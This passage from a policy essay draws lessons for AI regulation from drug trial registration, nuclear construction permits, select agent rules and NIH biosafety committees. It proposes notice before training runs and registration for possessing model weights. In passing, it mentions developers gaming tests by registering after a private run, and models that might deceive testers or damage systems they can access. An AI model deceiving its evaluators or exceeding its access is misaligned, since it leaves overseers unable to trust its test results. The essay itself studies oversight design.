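The drug deadlines would not work for AI tests. Registering a trial 21 days after the first patient enrols is usually early enough because the trial may run for years, but an AI test can finish in an afternoon. An AI developer could also easily cheat by running the test in private, looking at the score and then registering a "new" test with a threshold chosen to suit it. A drug company would need a second set of patients and another ethics approval to do that, whereas an AI developer needs only some computing time.

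One way around this is to register before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes this as a way to stop researchers from trying one language model after another until a study gives the answer they want. The team tested 14 existing models, then filed a full protocol on 25 March 2026 that committed them to using it on later models from four companies. Six eligible models followed, and the team treated only the first as the confirmatory test. A developer could similarly register its safety tests before a training run starts, when nobody can have seen the score. It would still have to explain any changes to the tests, since a new model may have abilities that need unplanned tests.

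Enforcement should be easier than for drugs. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could read every entry and ask about every missing result. Secrecy is the harder problem, because a public entry for a training run could reveal a company's plans to its rivals. The law could let developers file a sealed entry that opens later, as drug law lets sponsors delay results. But a two-year delay would be far too long for AI, since a company might replace the model several times before its scores became public.

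Registration would not make the work itself safer. A developer can register the wrong test and honestly report a reassuring score. Even if the test is the right one, the model could damage systems it has been given access to long before the results are due. The register would accurately record the plan, but it would not give anyone the power to stop it. In drug law, that power comes from the thirty-day wait and the clinical hold, neither of which is part of a public register.

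## Nuclear energy: permission before construction

A company that wants to build a nuclear power reactor in the United States needs a permit from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it pours the foundations, and the NRC's approval again before it loads any fuel. A drug sponsor, by contrast, can notify the government and start human trials if it hears no objection within thirty days.

There are two reasons to require permission before construction, even though an unfinished reactor with no fuel in it can't irradiate anyone. The first is that mistakes are easier to correct before anything is built. An engineer can move a cooling pipe on a drawing in an afternoon, but once the pipe runs through a metre of concrete, the same change may take months. The second is that money already spent makes it harder for the regulator to refuse. Suppose a plant costs $8 billion and the regulator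 decides, on the day crews finish it, that it is too close to a city. If the regulator refuses permission then, the company loses $8 billion rather than just its application, a region loses electricity it was counting on, and the regulator has to explain why it let the work go ahead.

### Three routes to a licence

The oldest route is Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1956 and has two steps. The company first submits a preliminary safety analysis report, covering the site, the planned design and the accidents that the plant must withstand. If the NRC accepts the report, the company gets a construction permit. It later submits a final safety analysis report on the completed design, and the NRC decides whether to grant an operating licence.

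The NRC may issue a construction permit while some safety questions about the design are open, provided that the company has identified them and has a research programme to answer them. There must also be reasonable assurance that it will have the answers by the latest completion date in the permit.

Under Part 50, a company can spend years building a plant without knowing whether it may run it. Part 52, which the NRC created in 1989, offers a combined licence for construction and operation. The company submits a much more complete design at the start, and the NRC settles most of the safety questions before construction. The licence also lists inspections and tests and the results the plant must achieve. Before the company loads fuel, the NRC must find that the plant has achieved them. This check is mainly about whether the company built the plant it described.

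In March 2026 the NRC added a third route, Part 53. The standards in Part 50 assume a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to carry away heat. A company with a different design had to request exemptions from rules that didn't fit it. Part 53 works for any type of reactor and makes more use of each plant's own risk analysis, according to the NRC's announcement. Companies can still choose between two separate licences and a combined one. Part 53 changes the evidence a company submits, but the company still needs permission before construction.

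### What counts as construction

A lot of money depends on the meaning of "construction", but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the law behind all three routes, doesn't define it. The NRC defines the term in section 50.10 of its regulations, and has changed the definition.

Before 2007, the NRC's definition of construction included clearing land and excavating, so a company needed a construction permit or a more limited authorisation before it could do either. The 2007 rule restricted the term to work with a "reasonable nexus" to radiation safety or to national defence and security. Companies could then clear a site, excavate, and build roads and fences without NRC permission. They still needed permission for the foundations and for a long list of equipment. The NRC took most of that list from its existing programme for monitoring maintenance, because the industry already understood and agreed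 on it.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to narrow the definition again. Under *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a part of the plant would count only if the way crews build it could affect its ability to perform a safety function. For example, a company could install a turbine in a separate building, well away from the reactor, without a licence if careless installation couldn't disable any safety function, even though the turbine's failure might affect safety once the plant is running. The NRC would set rules for operating the turbine later. The new definition would also exclude on-site emergency centres, which the 2007 definition covers. Companies would decide for themselves which parts count, although the NRC encourages them to discuss their plans in advance.

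The same proposal would let some companies begin much of the remaining work as soon as the NRC accepts an application for review. This would apply only to a design that the NRC has approved for reuse and that someone has already built and operated. The early work could not include the reactor vessel or the systems that cool and control the reactor. The company would build at its own risk, and the work would not affect whether it got a licence.

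The NRC took comments on the proposal until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The presidential order behind the proposal required final rules within 18 months, according to the NRC's list of current rulemakings. That made the deadline 23 November 2026, but the NRC appears not to have finalised this rule by early December.

### The reactor near Detroit

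In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court considered whether the government could allow construction of a nuclear reactor before anyone had shown that it would be safe to run.

In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, gave a company a permit to build a fast breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The site was at Lagoona Beach, on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. According to *Atomic Energy Law*, a law review note on the case, several unions objected that running the reactor would endanger their members' health and property.

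The Commission held hearings and kept the permit in force. It found reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk, but conceded that nobody had positively established that one could run without a credible chance of releasing large amounts of radioactive material. It expected research to settle the matter before the reactor started up. A federal appeals court found this insufficient and set the permit aside.

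The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), in an opinion by Justice William Brennan. According to the official summary, the majority held that Congress had created a step-by-step procedure. The Commission could issue the permit on a general finding of reasonable assurance and leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor. The Court would not assume that the Commission would fail to do its job at that point.

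Two justices thought it would be too late to settle the safety question after construction. Douglas, dissenting in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union*, argued that once a company has invested millions, momentum favours the company over the public, because the company wants to save its investment and the regulator wants to protect its reputation. "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant,'" he wrote. Senator Hubert Humphrey had the same worry when the Senate debated the Act. He proposed banning construction permits until the full licensing procedure was complete, but withdrew the amendment after the senator in charge of the bill assured him that a permit and a licence were equivalent. Douglas took this to mean that Congress wanted the safety question answered before construction.

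The majority's answer is the only workable one for a new technology. If a company had to prove that the first reactor of its kind was safe before building it, nobody could build one. But the Court had no real reply to Douglas on the pressure that sunk money creates, and trusted the Commission to resist it.

The reactor, Fermi 1, partially melted on 5 October 1966. A zirconium plate had come loose inside the vessel and blocked some of the liquid sodium that cooled the core, and two fuel assemblies overheated. The containment building held and nobody was hurt. The company repaired the reactor, restarted it in 1970 and closed it permanently in 1972.

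The accident is weak evidence for Douglas's argument. He feared that regulators would overlook doubts they already had because of the money at stake, but the loose plate was a fault they had missed. The company had added the plates late in the project as an extra safety measure, so even a perfect review of the original plans would probably not have caught the problem.

### Faster permits since 2025

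In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations and license reactors faster. A year later the agency had 27 rulemakings planned, according to its May 2026 summary. It had also issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower for a plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Like Fermi 1, TerraPower's reactor is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The company had started work on the non-nuclear part of the site in 2024, before it had the permit. In 2026 the NRC issued at least three permits for advanced reactors, including its first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years (NRC, 2026).

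Another change, in a rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026, affects demonstration reactors, which the Department of Energy and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) can authorise themselves. A company applying for a commercial licence can now cite such an authorisation to show that its safety features work. It must explain how the earlier evidence satisfies the NRC's requirements and account for any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which reproduces the agency's release, describes the rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order.

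Results from a working reactor are usually better evidence than calculations about an unbuilt one. The danger is that the NRC will accept another department's judgement along with its data. The executive order encourages this by directing the NRC to concentrate on new risks and leave alone those that the other departments have already addressed. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026) reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, promised no "rubber stamping", but it also reported doubts about the agency's independence.

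The NRC has also shortened the public hearing process through which outsiders can object to applications. These hearings often took years, but the agency now aims to finish most of them in about a year and the simplest in about six months, partly by starting them while its staff are still reviewing the application (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). A November rule focuses the NRC's independent committee of safety experts on new kinds of reactor and other significant safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026).

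The NRC maintains that its safety standards are unchanged, and nobody can yet check the effect on accidents because the new plants will take years to build. The order also tells the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring design changes once construction is under way. Builders have good reason to want this, since late changes are very expensive. But if the NRC has less power to correct a design later, it needs to find more of the faults before construction starts, and it is trying to speed up that review too.

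### A training run as construction

The closest thing to construction in AI is a large training run, which is expensive, can take months and is planned well in advance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that companies notify the government before each frontier run. As models become more dangerous, the notice could grow into a risk assessment, with evidence that the run is acceptably safe. The assessment would cover the abilities the company expects the model to have, protection against theft and plans for testing. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run. The paper also proposes a separate check before release, so the full scheme would be much like Part 50.

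He also proposes a way to catch developers that train in secret. Training a frontier model requires a huge data centre, so auditors could receive anonymised usage reports from the largest ones and look for undeclared runs. Governments could deny advanced chips to companies that refused to take part.

Douglas's argument applies to AI with at least as much force. Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on a model, and tests then show that it is very good at breaking into other people's computers. A regulator that heard of the model only then would have to decide whether to strand the investment while the company's rivals finished their own models. A notice before training wouldn't stop the company from spending the money, but before it did, the company and the regulator could agree on which test results would keep the model out of use.

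Those terms would have to cover internal use. A reactor's owner needs an operating licence before running the plant, even if nobody buys the electricity. But the owner of an AI model can still use it internally when it is barred from release, so to work like an operating licence, the second check would have to come before the model's first privileged work.

Legislators would also have to define a training run, and the history of section 50.10 suggests that developers would press them to keep narrowing the definition. Collecting data and running small experiments resemble clearing the site, and few people would want developers to have to give notice of them. The main run resembles pouring the foundations. But developers usually train the model further after the main run, for example to use software tools or work through long problems, and this can add dangerous abilities. A law that covered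 only the main run would let a developer move more of its training into the later stages, while a law that covered everything would require a notice for every minor update.

A full licensing procedure would be far too slow at the current pace of AI. The NRC's target for even the simplest hearings is six months, while the America First Policy Institute estimated in early 2026 that AI companies' internal models were two months ahead of their public ones. Requiring companies only to give notice would be much less burdensome. Belfield argues that it would add little work, because companies already assess risks when they plan a training run.

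### Calculating the danger in advance

The main weakness of the comparison is that engineers can calculate many of a reactor's hazards from its design. They know how much heat a given amount of fuel produces and how quickly it will overheat without cooling. NRC rules require applicants to analyse what would happen if the reactor lost its coolant, and whether the plant could withstand a loss of all its alternating-current power. Engineers can also estimate how likely an accident is. If a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of operation and the emergency pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, both will happen about once in 10 million years, provided the failures are independent.

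Nobody can do this for an AI model, because its behaviour depends on parameter values that don't exist until training produces them. Before a training run, the developer knows the model's size, the data and the amount of compute. It can use these to forecast fairly well how accurately the model will predict text, but not whether the model will be able to find security flaws or deceive its testers. Belfield would therefore use training compute as the trigger, as several AI laws already do, even though it is only a proxy for danger. A regulator that had to approve runs on this basis would be assessing guesses about what the model could do, and might approve nearly everything or nearly nothing.

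Still, the difference is one of degree, because the engineers at Fermi 1 could calculate only the accidents they had thought of. AI developers also have an advantage over reactor builders, who cannot run a half-built reactor. A partly trained model can already answer questions, so developers can test it during training.

AI developers could adapt the Part 50 construction permit, which allows open safety questions if there is a plan to answer them. In its notice, a developer could list the dangerous abilities it can't rule out, the points in training at which it will stop to test for them, and the scores at which it won't continue. It could also cite results from an earlier, smaller model, as reactor companies can now cite demonstration reactors, but it would then have to account for the differences between the two models. The most important difference would often be size, and developers find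 the effect of size on particular abilities hardest to predict.

The notice would also need to cover security from the first day of training, because a model stolen halfway through training can already work. A reactor doesn't pose this risk for most of its construction, because its fuel arrives late in the project.

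## Pathogens: registering what a laboratory possesses

A vial of plague bacteria is dangerous as soon as a laboratory receives it, whereas a half-built reactor is harmless until its fuel arrives. American law therefore requires a laboratory to register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it possesses any of the pathogens and toxins on a government list, whatever it plans to do with them. A company developing a vaccine, a university studying how a disease spreads and a collector who only stores them all need the same certificate. Earlier rules, prompted by a 1995 purchase of plague bacteria, covered only transfers. Congress extended them to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

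### Before the first vial arrives

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs the programme jointly with an agency of the Department of Agriculture. The rules for agents that threaten people are in Part 73 of the federal public health regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*. The lists in Part 73 have 44 entries, including the Ebola and smallpox viruses, ricin and a reconstructed form of the 1918 influenza virus. Thirteen of the entries are labelled "Tier 1" and are subject to stricter security rules.

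A certificate of registration covers one location, specific agents and specific activities, and lasts at most three years. A laboratory that wants to add an agent or start a new kind of work must apply for an amendment and wait for written approval. Amendments are never approved by default, so this kind of registration is a form of approval power. Approval can also be slow. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the programme's lessons for AI, cites a senior laboratory official who said one of her scientists faced a year's wait.

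Each person with access needs separate approval after an FBI background check. "Access" includes the ability to gain possession, so someone who holds a key to the freezer needs approval even if they never open it. Cleaners and repair workers who could reach the agents must have an approved escort at all times.

The laboratory must also appoint a responsible official with the authority to enforce the rules. This person must work on site, make sure someone inspects every registered room each year, and see that staff know how to reach a government hotline for reporting problems anonymously.

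A laboratory must have three written plans. The security plan deals with theft and unauthorised access, the biosafety plan with infection and escape, and the incident plan with emergencies such as a missing vial or a flood. Staff must test each plan at least once a year. A laboratory with Tier 1 agents also needs at least three security barriers. Either guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they arrive.

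Government inspectors can arrive without notice and copy any relevant records, including the inventory of stored agents and the log of everyone who entered. A laboratory can normally send an agent only to another laboratory registered for it, and the government must authorise the shipment in advance. If the package is more than 48 hours late, the recipient must notify the government immediately.

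The laboratory must report a theft or loss as soon as it discovers one, even if it has already recovered the material. It must also immediately report a release, which means that an agent has escaped its primary containment or exposed a worker. The laboratory must submit a full written report within seven days.

The Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered organisations in 2024, 17% of them commercial, according to its annual report published in September 2025. Officials carried out 196 inspections and denied access to 18 people, while 8,902 people had active security assessments. Laboratories reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth. None of the releases caused illness, death or spread beyond a laboratory, and the programme didn't suspend or revoke any registrations.

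The 273 reported releases are probably a good sign, because they show that laboratories report incidents in which nobody gets hurt. But nobody can tell from a count of reports how many incidents went unreported.

### Texas A&M and the missing reports

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University was infected with Brucella, a bacterium then on the list. CDC inspectors visited the laboratory 13 days after the exposure, but nobody told them about it, according to Claims Journal's *Congressional Report Questions Germ Labs' Security* (2007). The Dallas Morning News (2007) reported that in April 2006 three more researchers tested positive for exposure to Q fever, a disease caused by another listed bacterium. The university did not promptly report either incident.

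Texas A&M University notified the CDC of the Brucella infection in April 2007, a year after confirming it. That same month, the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, obtained documents about the infection through a public-records request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reasons for Public Distrust*.

The CDC then inspected the laboratory from 16 to 18 April, stopped the Brucella work on 20 April and stopped all work with select agents on 30 June, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). A spokesman said the agency had never issued such a broad suspension (CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*).

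In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay a $1 million fine. Most earlier fines had been between about $12,000 and $50,000, and the university had proposed $10,000 the previous September, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. Its new president, Elsa Murano, said she had offered the larger sum so that the research could resume sooner (CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008)). The suspension therefore seems to have put more pressure on the university than the prospect of a fine did.

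Confusion may explain part of the failure. A university official said that its health policy at the time had not required reports of mere exposure to Q fever, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports*. That doesn't explain why the Brucella case went unreported, because that researcher was ill. The government also alleged that the responsible official, whose job was to make self-reporting work, was unfamiliar with the rules and had failed to get approval for some experiments, according to HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins*.

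Inspections can't fully make up for this, since an inspector can count vials and test locks but may not learn of an infection if everyone keeps quiet. Unannounced inspections help somewhat. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a 2017 study by Bjork and Sosin of about 2,250 violations, which found that unannounced inspections revealed more high-risk violations than scheduled ones. Because Texas A&M is a public university, outsiders such as the Sunshine Project could also demand its records under state law, an advantage they wouldn't have with an AI company.

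### Where the list runs out

The programme covers only listed agents. SARS caused an international outbreak in 2003, but laboratories did not have to report possessing the virus to the CDC until December 2012, according to the Federal Register rule *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012). The more serious gap is in pathogens engineered from unlisted ones. A listed agent stays on the list when it is genetically modified, but a laboratory that makes an unlisted virus more dangerous may create something worse than many select agents and still have no duty to register it under Part 73.

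Some omissions are deliberate. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list, although certain hybrids of it with the original SARS virus are. One of the former CDC officials interviewed for *Catching bugs* argued against listing it because the extra red tape would slow research. Regulators can also remove agents from the list. Brucella was among those most often registered with the CDC in 2024 but is no longer in Part 73, so Part 73 wouldn't require Texas A&M to report its infection if it happened today.

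Weakened strains are another difficult case. A laboratory can ask the government to exclude a strain that no longer poses a severe threat, and the programme publishes the exclusions it grants. If anyone restores or increases the strain's ability to cause disease, the rules apply again. But a laboratory with only excluded strains doesn't have to vet its staff under the programme, so the FBI may never have checked the person who restores that ability.

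Part 73 also covers genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a laboratory that has this material must register even if it does not have the virus itself. It does not have to register a computer file that contains only the virus's genetic sequence, because the rule applies to physical material.

Regulators would struggle to replace the list with a rule based on danger, because danger is hard to predict. In 2010 a National Research Council committee considered whether the government could identify dangerous agents from their genetic sequences. As Anderson-Samways and Acharya recount, the committee concluded that it would be decades, if not more than a century, before scientists could predict traits such as virulence reliably enough for regulation. It also warned that the knowledge needed to make such predictions would help people design pathogens.

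The best argument for a list is certainty. A laboratory manager can usually read it and know whether the law applies, and inspectors can ignore minor pathogens such as common cold viruses. A regulator who judges each case separately needs more expertise and may be blamed for a wrong decision. But a list still leaves some uncertainty, because biologists disagree about where one microbial species ends and another begins. By 2016, this ambiguity had led to the destruction of microbe collections in 13 documented cases.

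Canada requires laboratories to hold a licence for work with human pathogens and toxins in general. Stricter rules apply to a list of especially dangerous agents, which account for 0.2% of the regulated work. An agent missing from that list can still fall under the general licence. Laboratories doing research must also submit a plan for managing the risks, including the risk that someone could misuse the results.

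### Possession of model weights

The AI counterpart of the vial is a file of a model's weights, or parameters. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run the model. A law based on possession would require a company to register before it held the weights of any model above some threshold. Since training produces weights from the first step, the company would have to register before training began.

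Unlike a trigger copied from the drug rules, a trigger based on possession would cover a company that never released anything, regardless of when internal use starts. It would also apply to everyone who later received the model file, such as a cloud provider or an outside tester, whom a notice before training would miss.

Much of Part 73 would carry over. The government could vet the engineers who can copy the weights, and the company could appoint a responsible official and submit a security plan. It would have to report a theft immediately. The certificate could also name permitted activities, as a laboratory's does. A company that had registered a model only for safety testing would need an amendment before using the model to write training code for its successor.

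A developer might want an exemption, like the one for weakened strains, for a model it had trained to refuse dangerous requests. But someone with the weights can often undo that training, so the exemption would have to end if anyone did. As with an exempt strain, someone nobody had vetted might already have the model by then.

The gap for genetic sequences is less of a problem because turning a virus's sequence into a virus takes a laboratory, materials and skill. An AI model's weights need only computers to run, so they are closer to the pathogen than to the sequence, even though they are also information.

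### An early proposal and what followed

*Catching bugs*, published in December 2023, predates most of the current debate about internal deployment. It treats the programme as a precedent for licensing AI development as well as release, but only for the most dangerous models. It recommends following Canada by combining fixed checklists with case-by-case judgement. It suggests slowing or pausing development if regulators can't predict what a model will be able to do, until they can. In the paper's view, federal inspectors could do the work with good training, although the government would probably find it harder to hire AI experts than biologists.

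Their evidence that the programme reduces risk is suggestive but limited. The programme suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, which they consider a fairly high proportion of the roughly 300 organisations registered in 2016. But that is less than one a year, and it shows only that officials enforced the rules, not how many accidents they prevented. The three experts they interviewed all thought registration was effective, but all had worked for the CDC.

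Later work has kept the comparison, as Delaney and Acharya did in 2025, but has not always proposed a licence. In the same year, Stix and colleagues recommended that companies limit who can use their most advanced internal models, with tiers of access and possibly security clearances, and share safety information with selected government agencies before internal use begins. These measures resemble the laboratory's access rules and written plans, but they do not include a certificate that the government can suspend. The CDC had power over Texas A&M because it could suspend the university's certificate.

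### Free copies and models without names

The first weakness in the physical comparison is that an AI model is easier to copy than a pathogen. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy it from another continent and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Pathogens pose a milder version of this problem. Someone can take a drop from a vial and grow more, but the drop has to leave the building, and growing it takes equipment and skill.

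AI companies also copy their models routinely, since they may run the same model on thousands of machines. Officials couldn't approve every copy as they approve every shipment of anthrax, but they could register the secure systems where copies may exist and require approval before any copy leaves them. Companies would need to report signs of unauthorised access, because a thief can copy a model without removing the original file.

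A possession rule would be even harder to apply to models with published weights. Everyone who downloaded the weights would have to register, which no agency could enforce. But if the law exempted published models, a company could escape its duties by publishing the weights, which may be the most dangerous thing it could do with them. The law would therefore need to require approval before publication, which goes beyond registering possession.

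The other basic difference is that a government can list an existing pathogen such as Ebola, but it can't name next year's models. The pathogen list took nine years to include SARS, and a list that slow would never catch up with an industry that replaces its best models several times a year. A law on weights would therefore have to describe the models it covers instead of naming them.

Part 73 defines some entries by shared features. One covers any species of Clostridium that produces botulinum toxin, and another defines a family of toxins by a chemical formula with variable parts. The rules also exempt small quantities, up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin and 1,000 milligrams of ricin. A training-compute threshold would work similarly, but regulators set those quantities for poisons whose effects scientists had already studied. By the time a test reveals a model's dangerous abilities, the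 company already possesses the weights. A possession rule would therefore probably have to use training compute to decide who registers, then test results to decide how strict the security must be.

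## Pathogens: reviewing the experiment before it begins

The select agent register does not cover a laboratory that makes an unlisted virus more dangerous. Another set of American rules, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Guidelines, applies to planned experiments. Under these rules, a committee at the researcher's own institution reviews certain genetic experiments and must approve the riskier ones before they start. The NIH, the US government's main funder of biomedical research, enforces the Guidelines through its grants.

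### From a voluntary pause to written rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread the tumour genes. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

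As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end it. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that some experiments with dangerous pathogens should wait. NIH issued its first Guidelines in 1976.

The pause was easier to arrange than one in AI would be. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody had a product to sell yet. NIH started with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Many experiments with a weakened laboratory strain of E. coli are now exempt.

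### Six tiers of experiment

The current Guidelines, from NIH (2024), sort experiments by how much review they need.

| Who must agree | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's director and the committee | Before the start, after at least 15 days of public comment | Giving a microbe drug resistance that it isn't known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to control |
| NIH's science policy office and the committee | Before the start | Copying the genes for extremely lethal toxins, such as botulinum |
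| The committee and any other body that must authorise the trial | Before the start | Transferring modified genes into human volunteers |
| The committee | Before the start | Modifying a microbe that causes human disease |
| The committee | It gets notice at the start and reviews the work afterwards | Creating genetically modified mice that need only basic containment |
| Nobody | No filing | Many experiments with the weakened E. coli strain |

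Under the Guidelines, research begins when someone introduces the recombinant molecule into an organism, a cell or a virus. Designing the molecule on a computer therefore does not count as beginning the research.

The researcher is the first to judge which tier applies. This is a weakness where the rules require only notice, because a researcher who underestimates the risk may have done much of the work by the time the committee disagrees. The rule is stricter for experiments that the Guidelines don't explicitly cover, which a committee cannot let start until NIH has decided what containment they need.

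### One experiment, from form to accident

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) has at least five members, who together must have the expertise to judge the work. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and must represent the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community. An official from the local health department could be one of these two. Nobody may help review a project they work on or have a direct financial interest in, except to answer the committee's questions.

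Suppose a university microbiologist wants to add a gene that makes the tuberculosis bacterium glow, so that she can watch an infection spread through a living mouse. The Guidelines sort microbes into four risk groups. The tuberculosis bacterium is in the third, for microbes that cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable. Such work usually requires the third of four levels of containment.

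The researcher files a registration document that specifies where the DNA comes from, what the inserted gene does, which microbe will receive it, what protein it will produce and what containment she plans to use. The committee independently assesses the containment and checks the rooms, the procedures and the training of her staff. One member is her collaborator on the project, so he leaves the decision to the others.

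The committee would also need to know how she will tell which bacteria have taken up the gene. Biologists often attach a second gene for antibiotic resistance, then kill every cell that lacks it with the antibiotic. If the resistance gene might make tuberculosis harder to treat, the experiment could move into the top tier and need approval from NIH's director. She chooses a gene for resistance to a drug that doctors don't use for tuberculosis, and the committee approves the work.

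Eight months later, a mouse bites through a technician's glove. At this level of containment, even a potential exposure requires an immediate report to NIH, the committee and the university's biological safety officer. Other significant problems must be reported to NIH within 30 days. If the microbiologist later wants to use a different gene, she must go back to the committee first. If she wants to move the work to a lower level of containment, NIH must agree too.

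### Grants as the legal hook

The Guidelines are a condition of NIH funding, so they don't bind everyone who does this kind of research. An institution that gets any NIH support for recombinant DNA research must apply them to all such research it conducts or sponsors, whoever pays for it. A university with that support therefore can't avoid review by funding a risky project from a private gift. If it breaks the rules, NIH can cut off funds for all recombinant research at the university or require NIH approval for every such project.

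This gives a university with hundreds of NIH grants a strong reason to comply, but it gives a company with none no reason to. NIH encourages such companies to comply voluntarily, and other laws may apply, such as the select agent rules if a company holds a listed pathogen. But a privately funded laboratory could modify an unlisted virus without consulting an IBC.

Legislators can close this gap while keeping the same kind of committee. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that made the Guidelines binding on recombinant DNA work in the city. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the rule evidently did not drive the industry away.

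### How good are the committees?

There seem to be no national figures on how often IBCs refuse experiments or how many accidents they prevent. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a critic of the biodefence industry that later exposed Texas A&M's unreported infection, asked hundreds of institutions for their IBCs' minutes. It reported that many could not or would not supply useful records, and that some committees hardly ever met, which would have left them little chance to review experiments.

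For decades, institutions had to provide their biosafety committees' minutes only to people who asked for them. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* now requires them to post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025 on a public website. Readers can easily spot a committee that never meets, but it is harder to tell from the minutes whether members understood what they approved.

Resources are another problem. NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026) records a meeting at which representatives of a campaign group wanted IBCs to have resources similar to those of other institutional committees. In NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026), campus safety staff warned that smaller institutions would struggle with a wider remit, and suggested anonymous incident reports. These are individual comments rather than measurements, though they come from people who know the work.

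The best argument for local review is that committee members know their own institution. They can inspect a safety cabinet in person, and may know which laboratory has high staff turnover. NIH could not do this for every experiment in the country. The institution also has its own reason to be careful, because it would suffer if a pathogen escaped. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) records that some microbiologists want to go further and replace certain NIH approvals with more autonomy for local biosafety officers.

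But the institution chooses the committee's members, benefits from the grants and competes for the scientists whose work the committee reviews. A member who blocks a colleague's project today may need that colleague's vote on a promotion next year. The conflict rule covers direct stakes in a project, but not this kind of pressure. Two outsiders on a committee of five can ask awkward questions, but the other three members can outvote them.

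Local review by an institution's own committee works best for experiments with familiar hazards, where outsiders can check the committee's decision against a written standard. It is least convincing for experiments that could start a pandemic, because the institution gets the credit for success while people everywhere bear the risk. The federal government has moved decisions about these experiments away from the institution.

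### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. In gain-of-function research, scientists give a microbe a new or stronger ability, often to learn how it might evolve. The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research (United States Government, 2026) followed on 20 July 2026 and replaces a 2024 policy that many university biosafety officers had found ambiguous.

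The new policy prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making an agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective
- making an agent resist treatment or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
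- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The ban applies only if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an uncontrolled outbreak or serious losses to farming. This condition matters because many routine experiments slightly change one of the seven properties.

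Research that only might produce such an outcome can still get funding after more review. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal falls into this category. If it may, the scientist and a review group of at least five experts at the institution weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding it, they also write a plan to keep the work from becoming the kind that is banned. A single outside body then makes a recommendation to the agency, within 90 days if practicable. It can also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that lead scientists said did not need this review.

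If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. For failing to recognise and report such research, the scientist and the institution can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years.

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of NIH called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The prohibition applies only to federal funding. The policy "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight but does not require it, though failing to do so may hurt their chances of getting such funding later. Institutions that receive federal funding must report privately funded work of this kind every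 year. According to the policy, a ban covering all American organisations would need new legislation.

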